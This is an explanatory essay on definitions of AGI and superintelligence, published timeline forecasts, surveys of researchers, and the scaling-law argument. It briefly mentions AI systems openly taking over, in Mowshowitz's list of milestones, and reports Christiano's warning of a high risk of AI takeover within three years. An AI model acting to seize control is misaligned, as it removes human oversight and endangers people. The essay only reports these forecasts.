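# When and how superintelligence might arrive: the arguments, and why they are often left unstated

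## What superintelligence, timeline and pathway mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed humans at virtually all mental work. Discussions of it usually assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, would come first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls AGI a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years, others not for many decades. Some writers argue that it would end human life.

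People in this debate often use one word for several different events. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree even on the year AGI had arrived. If two people can watch the same machine and disagree about whether it is AGI, their forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to compare.

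### Human level and above

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term, uses it for any mind that is far better than people at practically everything people think about. This definition excludes minds that excel only in narrow areas, but it doesn't specify how much better the mind must be or which people it must surpass.

*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), classifies AI systems by generality and performance. A system is either narrow or general, meaning it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels: "Emerging" systems match or slightly beat an unskilled person, "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th, "Exceptional" systems the 99th, and "Superhuman"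 systems outperform every human. The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system at the Competent level is roughly what most earlier authors meant by AGI, and one at the Superhuman level is artificial superintelligence (ASI).

The grid shows that people use "AGI" for quite different systems. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place at Exceptional, two levels above Competent. The grid doesn't specify which tasks make up "most tasks". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, tries to fill that gap with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

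Genewein and colleagues keep the Competent level as their meaning of AGI but set a much higher bar for superintelligence. They compare it with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, rather than with the best individual. The group spends ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably beat such a group on virtually all tasks, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Fixing the date stops the human standard from rising as people get better tools. It also excludes a group with unlimited technology, which could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

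They also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts only if adding a large group of humans to it would not improve its performance. They dropped it, partly because humans might amplify themselves with AI for a long time and so raise the standard indefinitely. They do not claim that any of these boundaries is sharp. Their definitions are based on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. On that measure, intelligence is a continuum, and AGI and ASI are regions of it.

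A machine could be a better engineer than any living engineer and still fall short of what a whole aerospace company does in a decade. It would be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition but not under Genewein and colleagues', which sets the bar for superintelligence in the strict sense.

### Three hard cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the easiest of the three to classify. Morris and colleagues list it as Superhuman but narrow, and Genewein and colleagues exclude it by name.

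A system that proves very hard theorems but fails at easy tasks is a more awkward case, and by late 2026 it was no longer hypothetical. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He had developed it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two bodies that maintain proof-checking software certified it the next day. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Yet when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the proof that month in his newsletter *AI #196*, he also called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's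 data on their internal use of AI to argue that the systems handle far shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmark charts suggest.

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The definitions differ in how much of it they allow. AGI requires competence at *most* tasks, so a system can fail at some easy ones and still qualify, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already. Superintelligence requires *virtually all* tasks, so lasting failures at ordinary work disqualify a system, even if it can prove hard theorems. Outdoing a large field of experts on one problem would not be enough. Claude and Alpöge arguably did that on this problem, but even that is unsettled because a rival human claim to a proof appeared on the day of the announcement.

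A million copies of an AI that is only as good as an average office worker, each working thirty times as fast, would put in 30 million worker-years every year. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of AI development, uses the same factor of thirty in its definition of a "superhuman coder", and measures it by how long a task takes, however fast the machine "thinks". Thirty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 300,000 worker-years, so by volume the copies would do a hundred times as much work in a single year.

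A large volume of work would not by itself make the million copies a superintelligence, though. A million average workers do not obviously add up to one good mathematician, and some problems have to be solved one step after another. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, so they would judge the collective by its output, and they say it is unclear on which kinds of problem groups of AIs outperform their members. If a single copy learns a specialism, its owner can duplicate the trained copy, memory included, as often as needed, so the workers might not stay average for long. Whether the million copies are a superintelligence is therefore an empirical question that the definition alone cannot settle.

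### Two milestones on the way

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates dates for several intermediate milestones, two of which recur throughout the debate. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, defines a SAR as an AI that "can fully automate AI R&D" and whose research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, equals that of the best human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The newer definition is a little easier to satisfy, because humans might still add something alongside the AIs.

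A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at almost every kind of mental work. The group's own definition of ASI sets a higher bar, requiring a lead over the best humans that is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

On the grid of Morris and colleagues, TED-AI falls fully in the general column, at the border between Exceptional and Superhuman. It falls short of superintelligence in the strict sense because it only has to match individual experts, not a whole research field. SAR is harder to place. Like AlphaFold, it needs great strength in only one field, but that field is building AI, so a SAR might soon build something more general. Mowshowitz calls both SAR and TED-AI "superintelligence", as do others, so a headline about superintelligence in a given year may refer to a machine that only does AI research.

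### When, by what route, how fast, and with what effect

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. In casual use it means a single year, often with no milestone stated. Mowshowitz lists several events whose dates people call timelines: a system gaining certain abilities, AI visibly affecting the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, human decisions ceasing to change the outcome, AIs openly taking over, and everyone dying. A person could expect the first of these soon without believing that the last will ever happen.

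The *pathway* is the causal route to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues discuss larger training runs, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AIs, and AI that improves AI, and they note that several may operate at once. Two forecasters can both predict 2035 but expect incompatible pathways. Evidence against one pathway, such as a shortage of chips, might then ruin one forecast and barely affect the other.

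*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years or decades. Either kind of takeoff is compatible with an early or late arrival of superintelligence. Simulations by the AI Futures Project range from runs in which AI goes from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in a few months to runs in which progress stalls until more computing power arrives. Takeoff speed and pathway are somewhat related, as the group notes that automating hardware production has longer lead times than automating software research.

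How long the effects take to spread through the economy is a separate matter. Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, since law, ethics and social resistance can delay use. Conversely, Genewein and colleagues argue that today's abilities could transform much office work if they became very cheap, even if the best systems never improved again. Slow economic growth is therefore weak evidence that a milestone is far off, and a boom would not show that superintelligence is near.

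### Training and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word. A program then calculates how to change each parameter to make the prediction less wrong, and adjusts them all slightly. After trillions of fragments, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, report that all major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the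 year's gains came largely without bigger training runs.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Running the finished model and doing experiments also take compute, so a company has to divide its chips among the three. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Most of that growth comes from spending on hardware, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold.

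Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets the same test score with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. The classic example is the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network that set a record in recognising photographs in 2012. That amount has since fallen about threefold a year, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models.

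Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with four times the chips and methods three times as efficient can do what would once have taken twelve times the chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 by 2.5 by 3, get 11.25, and round down to tenfold growth a year. The figure is somewhat uncertain because efficiency depends on the test used to measure it. Ten times the effective compute also doesn't make a system ten times as capable. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces one step a year.

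### How to read a forecast

Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think the chance of arrival is 50 per cent, but a median means little without the spread around it. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the full automation of coding, with a 10 per cent chance by mid-2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2085. He has since replaced those numbers, but a much longer tail on the late side is typical. With such a long tail, the mode, which is the single most likely year, comes before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built *AI 2027* around their most likely year. They later added a note that their medians had been somewhat later, because readers had taken the title for a firm prediction.

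One person can also give three dates without contradicting herself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster considers five courses of events equally likely.

| Case (20% each) | SAR | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| B | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
| C | 2031 | 2033 | 2037 |
| D | 2034 | 2039 | 2050 |
| E | 2045 | 2055 | never |

Her medians are the middle entries, 2031, 2033 and 2037. She says 2031 when asked when AI will take over AI research and 2037 when asked about superintelligence, which a careless listener could mistake for a change of mind. The last column has no average because one entry is "never", which is one reason forecasters prefer medians. The table also shows her views on how long takeoff lasts, counted from SAR: one year in case A and sixteen years in case D.

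Real surveys show the same effect on a larger scale. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

Conditions can shift a forecast just as much. Lifland and colleagues give theirs on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose the invented table's 60 per cent chance of SAR by the end of 2031 rests on the same assumption. If the forecaster also sees an even chance that governments or companies slow AI down on purpose, and only a 10 per cent chance of SAR by 2031 if they do, her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35 per cent. She could then honestly say "probably by 2031" if she assumes no slowdown, or "probably not by 2031" if she doesn't. A conditional forecast is also harder to prove wrong. If there is a deliberate slowdown and SAR has not arrived by the end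 of 2031, that doesn't disprove the 60 per cent forecast, because its condition was not met.

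## Published estimates of when superintelligence will arrive

In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said that superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months away. A month earlier AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had published a survey in which AI researchers put the automation of every occupation at 2098. Turner and the researchers disagree, but they were also talking about different milestones. Most surveys ask about AGI or something close to it, so a reader who wants a date for superintelligence has to add an estimate of how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take.

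### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than the AGI of Morris and colleagues but a lower one than superintelligence in the strict sense. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents had to consider whether such machines would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

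The 2023 round drew 2,778 responses, and 1,714 people answered this question. Half of them named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such machines. The other half gave the probability for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the average reaches 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so the 2047 date depends partly on the analyst.

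The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the fourth round, it was 2042. AI Impacts carried out that round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, so the answers predate everything that happened in AI in 2025 and 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, notes that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

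Other respondents in the same surveys were asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. The 50 per cent date for that was 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the December 2024 round. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the date for full automation should not be later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. In the December 2024 round it is 56 years later, and Portfolio reports that the researchers running the survey don't know why. Perhaps "automation" makes people think of machines replacing workers, which takes longer than building the machines. The change of wording moves the date about three times as far as eight years of AI progress did. The gap is much smaller for the 10 per cent dates. The 2024 preprint of Grace and colleagues'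 paper gives a 10 per cent chance of full automation by 2037, ten years after the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it asked about AGI, defined as an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

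The median of 2050 is conditional, so half of the 80 per cent falls before 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and summarising the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, 62.5 per cent of the conditional probability (0.5 ÷ 0.8) has to fall before the date, so the unconditional median is some way after 2050.

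Even the 40 per cent is only approximate, because the "median expert" is a different person on each question. Three imaginary experts might give AGI a 50, 80 and 95 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50, 90 and 10 per cent chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80 and 50, gives 40 per cent. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25, 72 and 9.5 per cent, with a median of 25. If their second answers were instead 10, 90 and 50 per cent, the two medians would be the same, but the median overall chance would be 47.5 per cent. To get the exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers together and then take the median.

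The specialists agree more closely on nearer milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects that by 2030 an AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters expect this by 2028 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters also expect AGI sooner than the AI experts do.

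Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities, give much earlier dates, but for AGI rather than superintelligence. In late July 2026, their median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The two questions set different tests for AGI.

### From AGI to superintelligence

AI Impacts did ask about the interval, but it asked far fewer people. In 2023, 282 respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and estimated how soon afterwards machines would be *vastly* better than humans at all professions. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. The typical respondent therefore thought a takeoff of months unlikely and saw a 40 per cent chance that the step would take more than thirty years. Adding these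 intervals to 2047 would give a crude median date for superintelligence somewhere between 2049 and 2077.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey that also asked how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after high-level machine intelligence. The median estimates were 20 per cent within two years of its arrival and 80 per cent within thirty. Both medians were the same in 2023, although researchers had brought forward their forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive by 14 years.

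In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as an AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He then estimates the time from AGI to two later milestones. The first is an AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, for which his median is four years. The second is an AI that could pack a century of technological progress into one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than two years, 50 per cent less than ten and 75 per cent less than fifty.

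Adding his medians gives 2044 for the stronger kind of superintelligence. The scenario he considers most likely is earlier, as is usual with long tails, with AGI in 2031 and superintelligence in the late 2030s. The time until AGI and the gap between AGI and superintelligence are probably also linked. Both would be shorter if AI turns out to be good at improving AI, and longer if computing power runs short. This makes very early and very late dates for superintelligence more likely than if the two were independent.

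Two smaller polls asked about both AGI and superintelligence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports the results. About 22 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years. Only 6 per cent thought that superintelligence exists, while about 21 per cent expected it in six to ten years and 13 per cent thought it might take more than 25 years. Just over half said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, though about two thirds thought it already existed or was at most five years away.

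IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes the second poll, which surveyed people in security policy. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Few respondents build AI, so their answers are better evidence of what Washington is preparing for than of when these systems will arrive.

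### What individuals said in autumn 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as seeing "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development does not slow. Patel's summary adds that this superintelligence would be powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano himself spoke of systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

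A one-in-three chance means he still thinks it probably won't happen within the year, but it is a large change from his earlier estimates. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave advanced AI a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. He cites two reasons for the shift, both from the preceding two months: the performance of AI systems on mathematics and computer science research, and a November report by METR, which tests AI models, on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also told the Toronto audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though this forecast is about control of AI rather than when the technology will arrive.

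Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he also worries that some people now treat its arrival that year as the baseline. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027.

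Turner made his remark at an NDTV conference in Delhi. He called AI abilities "spiky" and said the systems were "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but still lacked some common sense. He gave no probability, and "could be" is consistent with a wide range of them.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, wrote on 22 November that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people's choices over the next year would matter greatly, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He gave neither a probability nor a date. He argues, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI should soon be able to automate that research. But he also says that AI still needs context, know-how and knowledge of particular fields. Supplying these might take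 a long time.

Earlier statements by company leaders were just as loose. In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", a claim that a later arrival would not disprove.

People who expect a long wait are less likely to name a year. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is an exception. Before the events of that autumn, he had told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, dismissing the *AI 2027* scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't believe that language models lead to human-level intelligence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*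 quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, calling the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, likening the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis".

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more basic objection. In a passage Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that intelligence is not a quantity that runs from animals through humans to superintelligence. Any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If so, there may be no single moment when AI overtakes people in general, and asking for the date is a poor question. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his case requires only further increases of that kind. That seems a fair answer to the point about quantity, but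 it doesn't answer the point about experiments. Alexander's own estimates allow for that point, since he expects a long gap after AGI partly because new technology has always required a lot of tinkering with the technology before it.

The table puts the main estimates side by side. "None" means that the forecaster stated no condition.

| Who | When stated | Milestone | Condition | Date or probability |
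|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | Oct 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Oct 2023 | All occupations automatable | None | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Oct 2023 | Machines vastly better at all professions | High-level machine intelligence exists | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
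| AI Impacts, researchers, via Portfolio | Dec 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | As in 2023 | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, researchers, via Portfolio | Dec 2024 | All occupations automatable | None | 50% by 2098 |
| Dario Amodei | By early 2025 | AGI | None | "As early as 2026" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | Arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
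| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | Arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | Median October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
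| Alex Turner | Oct 2026 | Superintelligence | None | "Could be" 12 to 18 months |
| Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | Development does not slow | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | None | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Alexandr Wang | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | None | "Arriving", no date |

### The record of past predictions

People have been predicting when machines will reach human level for about as long as AI has existed as a field. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he was badly wrong. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay of October 2026, notes that this deadline has only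 just passed. Vinge also said that he would be surprised if it happened after 2030, so he could yet be nearly right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI for 2029 and a "singularity", an abrupt break in human history, for 2045. When he published those dates most people thought they were far too early, but 2029 is now later than Turner's date for superintelligence.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala systematically studied 95 such dated forecasts and found that more than a third placed the arrival of AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' dates were similar to amateurs', and the forecasts that had already failed were similar to those still open. Perhaps forecasters choose dates about twenty years away because that is near enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody will hold them to it.

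The latest AI Impacts date, 18 years after the survey, falls within that range. But between 2016 and 2024 the surveys' date moved 19 years earlier, whereas it would have moved a year later every year if researchers always said "in twenty years". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) provides weak evidence the other way, from before the recent boom. It describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, whose date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

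Recent mistakes about narrower questions have mostly been in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave only a 30 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, by 2040. Another quarter said 81 per cent. By the end of November 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge and Claude had produced their proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Even if one of the two turns out to be wrong, or if a proof made with a human partner doesn't count, 30 per cent by 2040 now looks far too low.

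Forecasters known for early dates have underestimated progress too. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had given only about a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that benchmarks then showed. Christiano says the most obvious fault in his past predictions is that AI has moved much faster than he expected. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

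This should bring forward a date for superintelligence somewhat, but less than it might seem. Benchmarks measure what is easy to score, and AI could pass every one of them early while the remaining parts of human work take decades. Simon's generation made roughly the mistake of overlooking that gap when early programs proved theorems. It is also hard to predict when particular abilities will arrive, even if progress is steady on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are. The AI Futures Project's own dates show how quickly new evidence can change a forecast. At the end of December 2025 the group pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, and eleven months later it expected an AI able to take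 over AI research in 2027.

### Who makes forecasts, and why

Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend such a conference. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* makes the same point about safety researchers, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to choose that career. Collections of individual predictions probably lean early too, because sceptics seldom give a number.

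AI Impacts reduces this problem by writing to everyone it can reach who published at six leading venues, on any subject. In 2023 it offered each participant $50, and 15 per cent of those it contacted responded. Researchers with more than a thousand citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average. The group found that seniority made little difference to views about extremely bad outcomes, but it may still affect the dates people predict. The response rate in the December 2024 round was 10 per cent.

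That survey's estimates may also be too late. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at academic venues. These people see the strongest models months before anyone else. If they are right to expect faster progress, a survey of published authors will miss part of what they know.

Company staff also have money at stake. Investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI, and many employees hold shares. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers regard the company leaders' claims as marketing spin, and that respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought simply scaling up language models was unlikely to produce AGI. When Wang praised Meta's record on safety in a follow-up to his warning, he was promoting his employer as well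 as informing the public. Sceptical executives such as Suleyman and Benioff have a financial interest too, because they sell AI products that fall well short of superintelligence.

Financial interest can't explain all the early dates, however. Metaculus users, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project don't sell AI models, and they give dates as early as many executives do. Turner has left Google. Christiano is harder to classify because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he uses his forecast to argue that companies should slow down. The independent forecasters read the same blogs and often cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached a date alone. Alexander, for example, says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project.

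## Reaching superintelligence by scaling compute and data

In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that an AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take "millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)" and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, quotes him as a prominent supporter of very short timelines. The remark also implies a pathway, since it treats such a machine as something a company could get by buying enough hardware. The argument for that pathway has three premises:

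1. An AI's performance rises predictably as developers train it with more compute and data.
2. Developers can keep increasing compute and data for years.
3. Performance does not stop rising at human level.

If all three are true, enough compute and data will eventually produce a superintelligence without any major new idea. They don't imply a date, though, because that also depends on how much compute a superintelligence takes, which nobody knows.

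### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates the resources used in training to the model's error. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its error, or *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that came next. A loss of 6 means the model gave that fragment about a 1 in 400 chance, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

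In 2020 researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss on unseen text fell smoothly as compute increased, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord calculates that halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. He calls this poor but predictable scaling, and notes that computer scientists would normally consider a problem intractable if the compute it required rose with the twentieth power of the quality they wanted. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss about threefold a year, but they don't change the exponent.

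Ord finds the same pattern outside the loss curves. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was clearly better than the last, though one would expect that from such a large increase in resources. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, it published charts showing accuracy in competition mathematics rising in a straight line as compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times more compute than the one before.

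The loss may make the returns look worse than they are. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 makes the right fragment about twenty times as likely. Nobody knows how much loss separates a competent engineer from a great one. Ord accepts that a model's practical value may rise much faster than its technical scores.

A scaling law also doesn't predict when a model will gain a particular ability. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and counts the answer as wrong if any digit is wrong. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time will pass about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per digit it passes 60 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it passes 90 per cent. The test score can therefore jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least some of the sudden new abilities people have reported are effects of this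 kind. Even if abilities improve smoothly, a forecaster would still have to know in advance which level of loss goes with which ability, and there are no data points for the ability to outperform a whole research field.

DeepMind's later experiments with a model called Chinchilla also found that loss fell more slowly at high compute than a pure power law would predict. Some slowing is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the loss to zero. Genewein and colleagues add that raw computing power has rarely been enough by itself, even in chess, where programs improved by searching more cleverly as well as by searching more. The evidence for predictable improvement is therefore strong for loss over the range tested, but extending it to superintelligence is a guess.

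### Ten billion times the compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, it would increase by a factor of ten billion in ten years. A company that can run one copy of an AI today could then run ten billion copies, more than there are people.

They also calculate a more cautious case in which spending stops growing. Improvements in hardware and algorithms alone then give 4.5-fold growth a year (1.5 × 3), which they round down to 4-fold, or about a million-fold over ten years. An AI job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

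The result depends heavily on how long the growth lasts:

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps growing (×10 a year) | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Spending stays flat from now on (×4 a year) | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
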